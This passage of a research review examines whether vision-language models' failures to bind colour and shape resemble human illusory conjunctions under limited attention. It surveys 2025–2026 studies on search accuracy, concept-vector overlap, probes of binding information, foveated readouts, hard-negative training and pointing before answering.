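Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, gave newer models a similar search, for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o scored 50%, the same as guessing, and o4-mini scored 54%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored 98%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% when it answered directly and 98% when it could reason first. Each figure comes from only 50 displays, so 98% means one error, but the improvement over GPT-4o is far too large to be chance. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still found the target when Wick blurred the letters to a smear a few pixels wide. They also counted one to four Ts among Ls correctly 96.7% and 99.3% of the time, respectively.

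Even the weaker models' failures on this task may not have been illusory conjunctions. A model that joined the red of an L to the shape of a black T would report a red T in displays that had none, but almost all the errors Wick recorded were failures to report a red T that was there. Opus 4.8's clearest remaining weakness was reporting a tilted bar when a display contained only vertical bars, which it did in 49 of 100 trials. That error could not have come from attaching one bar's tilt to another, because no bar was tilted.

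*Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports false alarms consistent with binding errors in three small Google models. In August 2025, the researchers had the models look for a yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares, in displays of up to 256 shapes, without letting them reason first. The models missed the yellow square in at most 9% of the displays that contained it. But in the largest displays without a yellow square, they reported seeing one more than half the time.

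The models were highly accurate when a yellow square appeared among yellow circles alone, so they could tell the shapes apart. The comparison between green circles and green Ls lacked this control. Adding blue circles to the yellow circles and blue squares made the models even less accurate, and their error rates in the most varied displays reached 40–50%, close to chance.

In three-dimensional scenes that also contained textured yellow cubes, however, the models usually missed the target, a plain yellow cube, and almost never reported one that was absent. They also missed about half the targets in the largest displays when the target differed from the other objects only in texture, a search that requires no binding. Zhang and colleagues describe these patterns as extreme response biases. A model that tends to answer "yes" in certain crowded displays will seem to make binding errors whether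 or not it has mixed up any features.

Counting many objects is still difficult for these models. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tested them on photographs of 8 to 80 objects, and the share of exact counts ranged from 11% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 52% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. With 61 to 80 objects, even the strongest models were right only about 20% of the time, and most wrong counts were too low. As with the identical shapes, these mistakes need not involve binding.

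### Overlap between concept vectors

Outside researchers cannot examine the representations inside most of the leading models, so they look for causes in smaller open ones. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B's representations of pictures of single coloured shapes. Objects that shared a colour or a shape had more similar representations than objects that shared neither. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from a compositional code and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from a conjunctive code. In a search task, the model's attention weights were highest for distractors that shared a feature with the target. Training models to point to objects one at a time eliminated the binding errors.

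Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, looked for a direct relation between such similarities and errors. They computed a "concept vector" for each concept, such as "red" or "red square", by averaging a model's activations over many pictures containing it, subtracting the model's overall average activation and scaling the result to length 1.

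To check that the models used these vectors, the researchers edited the representation h of every patch of a picture. To replace concept A with concept B, they computed

h′ = h − (h·v_A)v_A + (h·v_A)v_B.

The edit removes the part of h that lies along A's vector and adds the same amount along B's. When A was red and B was blue, the edit made Qwen2.5-VL describe a red rose in a photograph as blue.

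The table gives success rates for changing a colour in photographs and for changing a whole object in pictures of several shapes. An object change counted as a success if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and still described a third correctly. The table also compares the averaged vectors with vectors from linear probes that detect the same concepts.

| | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
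|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changed, averaged vectors | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Colour changed, probe vectors | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Object changed, averaged vectors | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Object changed, probe vectors | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The probe vectors rarely worked in two of the three models, so a probe's success at detecting a concept did not mean that those models used the direction the probe found.

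Savietto and colleagues then gave the models a search task with 2 to 40 coloured shapes and questions such as whether the picture contained a purple heart. For each picture, they calculated how similar the target's vector was to each distractor's and kept the highest value. They grouped the pictures by this value and correlated it with accuracy across the groups. The correlations were −0.90 for Qwen, −0.90 for InternVL and −0.97 for Gemma when the target was present, and −0.83, −0.88 and −0.69 when it was absent. Similar distractors made the models miss targets that were there and report targets that were not. In their conclusion, the researchers describe the correlations with accuracy as stronger than 0.83, but Gemma's was only −0.69 when the target was absent.

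These high correlations are less informative than they seem. Averaging within groups removes the differences between individual pictures, so similarity may be a poor guide to whether a model will fail on any one of them. The highest similarity also tends to rise with the number of distractors. With six colours and six shapes combined at random, a single distractor shares a feature with the target 29% of the time, but at least one of ten distractors does so 97% of the time. Adding distractors also makes a search harder for other reasons, and the correlations do not separate these effects.

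A false alarm caused by one similar distractor may not be a binding error either. If a model mistakes a blue heart for a purple one, the purple may not have come from a purple star elsewhere in the picture. Checking whether the mistake persists without the star would settle this. The editing experiment shows that the vectors affect the models' answers, but not that the overlap between them causes the mistakes. To show that, researchers would have to change the overlap and see whether the errors changed too.

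In another task, the models chose which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was closest to a given colour. Their confidence correlated more strongly with the similarity of the colours' vectors (0.78–0.84) than with the distance between the hues (0.60–0.66). But the two measures predicted which square a model would choose about equally well. This task involves confusion between similar colours and does not require binding.

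### Losing the pairings in a summary

Overlapping patterns would matter less if a model represented each object separately. Many vision-language models start with a vision transformer, which divides a picture into small patches and produces a list of activations for each one. It usually also produces a summary token, which is a single list of activations for the whole picture. Huang and colleagues measured how much information about the pairings remains in the patch activations and in the summary token.

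Their measure of binding information is

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z).

O is the object code, which lists the objects present, and Z is the representation. H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before Z is known, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If Z identifies every object, H(O | Z) is zero and the binding information equals H(O).

The test used eight colours and eight shapes, which make 64 possible objects. Each picture used six of the colours and six of the shapes, and contained 18 of their 36 possible combinations. Knowing the colours and shapes in a picture was therefore not enough to determine which 18 objects it contained. Because the researchers generated the pictures, they could calculate the entropy H(O) by counting the possible scenes. It was 39.9 bits for the test pictures, of which the list of features accounts for 7.0.

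To estimate H(O | Z), they trained a series of probes, each of which predicted the probability that a particular object was present. Each probe was given the representation and told which of the objects earlier in a fixed list were present. The sum of the probes' average losses, in bits, is the estimate of H(O | Z). A poor probe makes this estimate too high, so the method tends to understate the binding information. The test pictures used selections of colours and shapes that were absent from the training pictures, so the probes could not succeed by memorising scenes.

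The table gives the results for DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. The last column covers only the information that the list of features does not supply.

| Representation | Probe | Binding information | Share of total | Share beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 17.9 bits | 44.9% | 37.9% |
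| Summary token | Deep network | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patches | Weighted average, then quadratic | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The patches contain nearly all the binding information, so the network does detect which features go together. Much of the loss of binding information happens when the network condenses the picture into one summary token, and what it loses is mainly the pairings. Estimates from the best probes' losses put the feature information at about 5.7 of 7.0 bits in the summary token, compared with 5.8 in the patches.

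The summary token may contain binding information that even the deep network failed to extract. But that probe had about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic one and recovered only 1.5 bits more, which suggests that little was left to find. Unlike a linear probe, which can only add activations, a quadratic probe can multiply them together. Huang and colleagues also tried a quadratic probe that used the same weights for "red" in every red object and for "square" in every square one. It lost only 2.4 bits, so the pairings that survive in the summary seem to be products of colour and shape, much as in a tensor product.

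This loss matters most for models like CLIP, which compare a caption with a single vector for the whole picture. It cannot directly explain the errors of a vision-language model that passes every patch to its language model. Huang and colleagues point out that their probes measure what someone can decode, not what a model uses. They trained the probes on 39,200 pictures with every object labelled, whereas a language model learns to use the patches through its own training objective and may never learn to extract the pairings that a probe can find.

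### The same patches with a different readout

Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, kept the image model SigLIP fixed and changed only how a small classifier read its patches. Each picture contained one small target among 10 to 50 distractors, and the classifier had to identify the target's colour and shape from six possible answers. In a second version of each picture, the target had swapped colour, shape or both with a distractor. A classifier scored a point only if it was right about both versions.

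A classifier that used the average of all the patches scored 3.5%, and one that used SigLIP's own summary scored 3.2%, compared with 2.8% for guessing. The researchers' "foveated" classifier, which used a weighted average of the patches and learned the weights without being given the target's location, scored 93.5%. A classifier that received only the patches around the target scored 99.3%. When the target appeared alone, every classifier was at least 99.6% accurate.

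Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute the failures to dilution. If a change affects M of the N patches, the average over all patches moves by only M/N of the typical change in those M patches. A target that overlaps four of the 729 patches can therefore move the average by only about half a percent of that change, while the distractors vary freely from picture to picture.

Dilution is probably only part of the explanation. The exchange alters a distractor as well as the target, and both versions of a picture contain the same colours and shapes. If the patches used a purely compositional code, the two changes would cancel and the averages would be identical however small the dilution, a problem known as the superposition catastrophe. A second task offers suggestive support for this reading. All the shapes were black, and the researchers changed only the target's shape, so no other change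 could cancel it. The target was only half as wide, but the average and the summary scored 58.9% and 53.6%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. However, the tasks also differed in other ways, such as the number of possible answers.

The coloured pictures also show how a loss of binding can produce a shortcut. Increasing the number of distractors with the target's shape from one to three raised the averaging classifier's accuracy by 28.4 points. The same increase in distractors with the other possible target shape lowered it by 24.9 points. The classifier could not match the target to its shape, so its answers seem to have depended on which shape was more common in the picture. The foveated classifier's accuracy stayed between 97.2% and 98.6% throughout.

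The advantage was smaller on photographs, where the classifier had to name the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as the upper animal and the lower one, and get both right. A classifier given the average of the patches scored 4.3%, compared with 2.3% for one given only the questions. With a weighted average that depended on the question, the score was 17.0%. Even with the object's location supplied, it was only 33.0%, partly because many colour labels were unreliable or ambiguous.

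### Which patches belong together

A network also needs a way to tell which patches belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested for this by training probes on pairs of patches from photographs of ordinary scenes. For two patches with representations x and y, the best probe calculated

(W₁x)·(W₂y) + b

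and converted the result into a probability that they belonged to the same object. The matrices W₁ and W₂ differ only in the signs of some rows, so the order of the patches makes no difference.

With DINOv2-Large, the probe classified 90.2% of the pairs correctly. Always answering "different objects" would have given 72.6% accuracy, so the probe avoided almost two thirds of that baseline's errors. Accuracy was 84.2% for a network trained on labelled images and 82.9% for CLIP, but only 76.3% for a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. All of these networks are vision transformers, so the signal depends on what they learned and not on the architecture alone.

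The signal also separates objects of the same category. In a picture with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat, the middle layers distinguished the individual cars, but later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together. A model that uses only the last layer could therefore lose a distinction the middle layers had made.

Li and colleagues suggest that each patch's representation is the sum of a feature component and a binding vector. Two patches have similar binding vectors if they belong to the same object and different ones otherwise. The idea comes from work on language models, where researchers found vectors that link a person to an attribute and could edit these vectors to change which person had the attribute.

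Li and colleagues tested whether the binding vectors matter by estimating them with the probe and shuffling them among the patches of a picture. They then retrained a readout to outline each object. The overlap between predicted and true outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. Replacing each binding vector with the average for its object, using the true outlines, raised the overlap to 37.0%. This is some evidence that the vectors are useful, but shuffling them could also have damaged information about features. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance.

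People tend to see a continuous contour as belonging to one object. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) tested whether vision transformers use the same cue to group patches. They made pictures of two identical blobs, so that neither colour nor shape could distinguish them, and trained probes to tell whether two patches came from the same blob. They then broke up the contours by rotating or moving the patches. The probes did better on the intact blobs, but stayed far above chance on the broken ones. Continuity is therefore one cue among several, which probably include how close together the patches are.

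The probes had trained only on intact blobs, so the broken ones were also out of distribution for them, which alone might have lowered their accuracy. Tartaglini and Lepori therefore looked for the mechanism inside the networks. Some attention heads gave a neighbouring patch much more weight when a contour continued into it, and the same heads tended to respond to continuity in blobs, open curves and photographs. When the researchers disabled the five most sensitive heads before the layer a probe was reading, accuracy usually fell more for intact blobs than for broken ones. Disabling random heads often had a less selective effect.

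### Training on near misses

Lo's analysis of CLIP-like models suggests that models fail to bind because training seldom penalises wrong pairings. If so, developers could add examples that do, such as questions with hard negatives. A hard negative is a wrong answer that differs from the right one in a single detail, such as "left of" instead of "right of". Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, trained three open models on questions about position, colour, number, and how parts and objects are related. Each question had one right answer and two hard negatives.

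The table gives accuracy on spatial questions from a separate test, CV-Bench, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Before training | Trained on all question types | Trained on spatial questions only | Trained on the other types only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.6% | 60.8% | 64.5% | 57.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 62.8% | 85.9% | 87.1% | 66.1% |
| Idefics2-8B | 63.8% | 69.8% | 68.7% | 66.1% |

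Most of the improvement required training on spatial questions, so the models did not learn a general binding ability that transferred from colours and numbers to positions. But LLaVA-NeXT learned more than a list of right answers, since about two thirds of its gain also appeared on spatial words that had occurred in training only as wrong options.

The improvement was much less clear elsewhere. On new questions from Chodavarapu's own benchmark, only LLaVA-NeXT improved significantly, by 6.9 points. On true-or-false statements about spatial relations, no model gained more than about 3 points, and LLaVA-1.5 answered "true" too often after training on the other question types.

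Some hard negatives were also easy to reject without the picture. One question asked how a man and his pants were related, and common sense rules out the answer that the pants were wearing the man. On 500 questions of this kind, six models scored 66–95% when a plain grey image replaced the photograph. With one wording of the prompt, all six were more accurate with the grey image than with the photograph. A model trained on such questions can reduce its loss by learning which statements are plausible, without learning to bind anything in the picture.

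## Does the analogy with unattended features hold?

A model that calls a green square a circle and a person who briefly sees a red square that was never there both seem to have combined real features wrongly. As an argument, the comparison has four steps:

1. Without selective attention, people register the features in a scene but join them unreliably.
2. Learned models also register features without a step that joins them correctly.
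3. When models fail on unfamiliar input, they have detected the features correctly and joined them wrongly.
4. Something like selective attention should therefore remove these failures.

Different researchers defend different steps of the analogy. Treisman and Gelade made the claim about people. Chodavarapu points out that the usual vision-language designs have no component for binding features to objects, so self-attention layers trained on text have to do it. Greff and colleagues make the broadest claim, that poor generalisation comes from a lack of binding, and they count image networks' reliance on texture among the symptoms. Campbell and colleagues apply the comparison only to scenes with several objects, where they find the models' limits "strikingly similar" to those of rapid human vision. They suggest serial attention as one remedy.

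The forum post *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors* reverses the comparison, treating illusions as the brain's version of a network's errors on unfamiliar input. One commenter objects that people have a small set of easily interpreted illusions, whereas an attacker can make a network give almost any wrong answer.

The evidence about people supports a weaker form of the analogy's first step. In Henderson and McClelland's account, people can join the features of a few well-separated objects unless their attention is engaged elsewhere. This evidence concerns which features people join, not how much weight they give each cue, so the analogy fits binding errors better than shortcuts.

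### Detected but not joined?

Some models don't reliably detect even simple features in a scene with several objects. Chodavarapu showed LLaVA-1.5 scenes of one to five flat coloured shapes and asked whether a given colour was present. The error rate rose from 6% with one shape to 42% with five, although the question requires no binding. The leading models of 2024 did much better and could find a green circle among any number of red ones. When a model learns a shortcut, the feature it fails to detect may be the one that matters most, as in the networks that started from random weights and learned too little about birds.

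Models also join features more than the second step allows. They may lack a dedicated component for it, but Huang and colleagues found that the patches of a vision transformer contain nearly all the information about which features are paired. In such cases, the model represents the pairings but fails to use them in its answer.

In some errors, the model clearly combines features that belong to different objects. Huang and colleagues cite a test in which a model had to describe one block of a grid puzzle. It reported a triangle with an X inside, combining parts of two neighbouring blocks. Cutting the grid into separate images made such errors much rarer.

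It is less clear that wrong feature combinations explain other failures. Chodavarapu tested whether models that combine features badly on a picture also tend to report objects that are not in it. Across 200 pictures, the correlation was about −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.09. The measurement was noisy because each picture had only a few questions and a single model answered all those about missing objects, but the result still rules out a moderate link.

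### Shortcuts with the right object in view

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with a different colour for each digit. It scored 100% on the training pictures and 23% on pictures in which the colours no longer matched the digits. In one example, the network classified a zero as a nine because the zero had the colour of the training nines. A map of the regions that influenced the answer highlighted the zero itself. The network had given colour too much weight, but it had not combined features wrongly, since the colour belonged to the zero and there was no other object in the picture.

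Recent vision-language models make a similar mistake. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary animal and the same animal with an extra tail, and asked 16 models to count the part that had been changed. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors on the altered pictures, compared with about a third if they had chosen evenly among the three wrong options.

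This case has something in common with feature integration theory, which holds that expectation fills in what attention has not joined. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models attended less to the counted parts when they gave the usual number, and that strengthening attention to those parts reduced the bias. Models were much more likely to give the usual number when a part was missing than when there was an extra one. But other ways of encouraging a closer look had small effects. Warning the models that some pictures were altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and letting four of them reason first raised it by 3.8 points.

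Stammer and colleagues tested more directly whether attending to the right objects removes a shortcut. They made computer-generated scenes in three classes. Scenes in the first class contained a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube was always grey in training but could be any colour in the test. The table compares an ordinary convolutional network with a model that first separates the scene into slots, one for each object, and lists each object's colour, shape, size and material.

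| Model | New pictures with the training correlation | Pictures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| The same, steered towards the relevant objects | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Model with a slot for each object | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| The same, trained to follow the true class rules | 100% | 91.3% |

The researchers steered the convolutional network by marking the relevant objects in the training pictures and penalising the network when other regions influenced its answers. It then relied visibly more on the marked objects, but its accuracy hardly changed. Steering worked better on a version with seven classes, where accuracy rose from 84.5% to 89.3%.

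The model with slots did better than the convolutional network but still used the shortcut, and its accuracy on the class with the grey cube was only 53%. Its lists already recorded which colour went with which shape, so it didn't have to bind them itself. *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) used similar slots but supplied the correct class rules instead of learning them, and accuracy exceeded 98% both with and without the correlation. The object descriptions were therefore good enough, and the first model failed because of the rule it had learned.

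Attending to an object can't remove a shortcut like this one, because selecting the cube selects all its features, including its greyness. Selection can help when the misleading cue lies outside the object, such as the grass around a cow. This may be why cutting objects out of their backgrounds worked so well for Rubinstein and colleagues.

### What overlapping codes change

If a model's code is compositional, its features might seem unattached to their objects, like unattended features in Treisman and Gelade's theory. In the similarity analysis by Haputhanthri and colleagues, three models scored higher for a compositional code than for a conjunctive one: Qwen2.5-VL (0.93 vs. 0.63), LLaVA-1.5 (0.83 vs. 0.56) and Gemma 3 (0.62 vs. 0.46).

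A purely compositional code would get the same conjunctive score as Qwen2.5-VL, 0.63, so this score is not evidence that the model's code is partly conjunctive. The test used four colours and four letters, which make 16 objects. Suppose the compositional pattern assigns a similarity of 1 to identical objects, ½ to objects that share one feature and 0 to the rest, while the conjunctive pattern assigns 1 to identical objects and 0 to all others. Over the full 16 × 16 grid, these two patterns correlate at 0.63.

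But the analysis used single-object pictures and looked only at the patch that contained the object. A model can describe every object compositionally and still keep the pairings of features if it holds the descriptions in separate patches. Features in these models are thus usually attached to a place. Even the summary token, which has no separate places, keeps some of the pairings, apparently as products of colour and shape. These products are partial conjunctions, which a list of unattached features would not contain.

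Campbell and colleagues instead infer the code from the errors. They argue that binding errors imply that a model uses compositional representations, because conjunctive ones would not interfere with each other. Conjunctive representations do avoid interference if their patterns are all orthogonal, but a conjunctive code with overlapping patterns can still confuse similar objects, as the tensor-product calculation shows. The similarity analysis is therefore better evidence of a compositional code than the errors are.

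Overlap also makes some errors much more likely than others. The errors of vision-language models depend on how similar the objects are and on what usually goes together, as with the purple lemon. If the models paired features at random, a shape would be equally likely to get any other object's colour.

Human errors also follow a pattern. *Setting up for failure* (2025) discusses memory experiments in which people see coloured items and later report the colour of the item at a marked place. They sometimes report another item's colour, more often when that item was close to the marked place. According to the paper, most of the evidence suggests that people pick the wrong item from memory, where its colour and place are still correctly linked.

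A model that gives a neighbour's colour may likewise have read a correct pairing from the wrong patch. Asking for a second feature would help to distinguish this from a binding error. A model that has selected the wrong object should give both the neighbour's colour and its texture, whereas a model that has made a binding error could mix features from the two objects.

### Attention in people and in transformers

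Transformers have an operation called attention, which might suggest that they already have the remedy. In this operation, each position in the input, such as an image patch or a word, collects information from the others. The new information at position i is

α_i1 v_1 + α_i2 v_2 + … + α_iN v_N,

where v_j is the information that position j supplies. The weight α_ij is proportional to exp(q_i·k_j/√d), and the weights for each position add up to 1. The network computes the query q_i from position i and the key k_j from position j, and d is the length of these lists. A larger dot product between query and key means a larger weight.

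All positions do this at the same time. Nothing in the formula makes the weights concentrate on one object or keeps the features of different objects apart. If every dot product is the same, the result is a plain average, which loses the information about which features belong together.

Reviews disagree about how closely attention in machine learning resembles human attention. *From Cognition to Computation* (2024) describes it as a form of selective attention, because giving more weight to some elements leaves less for the rest. *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) says it lacks top-down selection. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) distinguishes it from top-down attention in the brain, where higher regions send signals that change the processing in sensory areas. The paper allows that attention drawn by a conspicuous stimulus could count as a limited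 variant of self-attention. *Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that deep learning mostly selects among a network's internal states and seldom among raw sensory inputs.

The models' errors are more useful than the definitions for judging the analogy. LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL have attention in every layer but still make mistakes in crowded scenes. Qwen2.5-VL also attends to distractors that resemble the target, which suggests that attention can spread interference as well as prevent it.

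The slots in Stammer and colleagues' model come closer to selection. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues, 2025) explains that slots compete for the parts of an image over several rounds. If one slot takes 90% of a patch, the others share the remaining 10%. Ordinary transformer attention has no such limit, so every position can give the same patch a large weight.

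Ordinary attention can nevertheless learn to select among its inputs. The foveated classifier that Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained uses nearly the same formula with a single query. For the coloured shapes, that query was the same list of numbers for every picture, yet the classifier identified most of the targets missed by a classifier that averaged the patches.

The researchers also measured how much each representation changed when only the distractors changed, relative to how much it changed when the target did. As the pictures became more crowded, this ratio rose from 7 to 15 for the average but stayed near 0.3 for the foveated classifier. On photographs, where the question determined the query, the classifier in effect used about five of the 729 patches.

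This is good evidence for the fourth step in the case of binding errors. The classifier selected once instead of going through the objects one at a time, so the remedy does not have to be serial.

### Learning to point

Haputhanthri and colleagues tested a remedy in which the model processes one object at a time. They began with Molmo-7B, an open model trained to count objects by writing each one's coordinates before giving the total. As Molmo wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention centred on the corresponding object, most precisely in layer 19. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model tended to write the other object's coordinates, so the attention weights helped determine which location it wrote.

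When these replacements gave Molmo the pattern for a later object, it continued counting from there and skipped the objects in between. It did not start again when given the pattern for an earlier object, so it must have kept some record of what it had already counted.

The researchers then trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL to search and to count. One version answered directly, while the other first pointed to the objects one at a time, writing each one's coordinates, shape and colour. For the search task, they used 2,000 training pictures, each with 50 coloured letters and at most one target. The test pictures could contain up to 50 targets, which were combinations of colour and letter that had not been targets in training.

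Both versions were nearly perfect with one target, but only the pointing version stayed accurate with more. In the counting task, the training pictures contained up to 10 objects and the test pictures contained 11 to 15. The direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on the larger numbers, while the pointing version generalised well, even when the objects were more varied or less varied than in training. With photographs, the pointing version again did better on larger numbers, although both versions did poorly even on numbers in the training range.

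A learned shortcut explains Haputhanthri and colleagues' results better than their conclusion that pointing eliminates binding errors. The direct version could find one target among 49 distractors that shared its features, which is the condition that most requires binding. Extra targets should have made the search easier, but the direct version had evidently learned a shortcut, as the researchers themselves suggest. It might, for example, have looked for one letter that differed from all the others, which works for a single target but fails for 30. When all 50 letters were targets, there was no other colour or shape to attach wrongly, so any failure there cannot be a binding error.

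The 0% accuracy in counting has a similar explanation. No correct answer in training was higher than 10, so a model that had learned to choose among those answers would always be wrong when the correct answer was above 10.

Pointing also had an advantage that grew with the number of targets, because the model stopped as soon as it found one. With targets placed at random among 50 letters, it would have to check 25.5 letters on average if there were one target, but only 1.6 if there were 30.

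### Why pointing helped

The pointing version processed objects one at a time, produced more output before answering and learned from far more labels. Any of these differences could explain its success, so Haputhanthri and colleagues trained further versions on other formats.

| Format | What the model wrote before its answer |
|---|---|
| Direct answer, longer prompt | Nothing |
| Dots | A row of dots |
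| No coordinates | Each object's shape and colour, with dots in place of the coordinates |
| Description first | Each object's shape and colour, then its coordinates |
| Shuffled | Each object's coordinates, then its shape and colour, in random order |
| Pointing | Each object's coordinates, then its shape and colour, in a fixed order |

The pointing format worked best. Extra computation alone does not explain the gain, because a longer prompt or a row of dots also gives the model more steps in which to compute. Extra labels do not fully explain it either, because the description-first version learned from the same coordinates, shapes and colours and wrote about as much, but did worse.

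That version and the version without coordinates also went through the objects one at a time, so processing objects serially was not enough to match pointing. Writing the location first seems to be what matters, because it makes the model choose a place before it names what is there, much as attention selects a location first in Treisman and Gelade's theory.

Every version that learned from a label for each object also wrote about the objects in sequence, so the comparison doesn't show how much the labels contributed to the gap between direct answers and the serial formats as a group. These labels make a shortcut less useful, because a model can't work out 50 separate descriptions from one general impression of a picture. Some of the gain may therefore come from richer training, which has no counterpart in the theory of human attention.

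Instructions alone were not enough, since Qwen2.5-VL counted very poorly with the same pointing prompt before its extra training. The researchers also had to generate correct sequences of points for each task, and they doubt that this is feasible for a broad range of tasks.

### Keeping or dropping the analogy

The best reason to keep the analogy is that brains and models face the same problem whenever they represent "red" in the same way for every object. Several conditions that make people's errors more common, including searches for combinations and scenes whose objects share features, also affect models. Campbell and colleagues also report that the models' counting limit was close to the four to six objects that people can judge at a glance. The analogy has been useful in research because it led researchers to test whether models do better when they select a place before reading its features.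 Results from both the pointing format and the foveated classifier suggest that they do.

For binding errors, the analogy holds if "attention" means selecting the right information before combining it. It doesn't hold in the stronger sense that features stay separate unless they are selected, because the patches already contain most of the pairings. Scholte and de Haan make a similar claim about human vision, so unselected features may not stay separate in people either.

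The best reason to drop the analogy is that it suggests the wrong fix for shortcuts. A network that misclassifies a zero as a nine because of its colour needs training examples in other colours, or a readout that gives colour less weight. More attention to the zero would not help, because the misleading colour is part of the zero. Attention can help when the cue is in the background or when the model has missed part of an object, but neither case requires the model to have combined features wrongly.

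Progress on the two problems has also been uneven. In Wick's tests, GPT-4o only guessed on a search task that Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually got right, even without reasoning first. Also without reasoning first, the later Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on the ordinary pictures in Alzahrani and colleagues' test but 47.5% on the altered ones.
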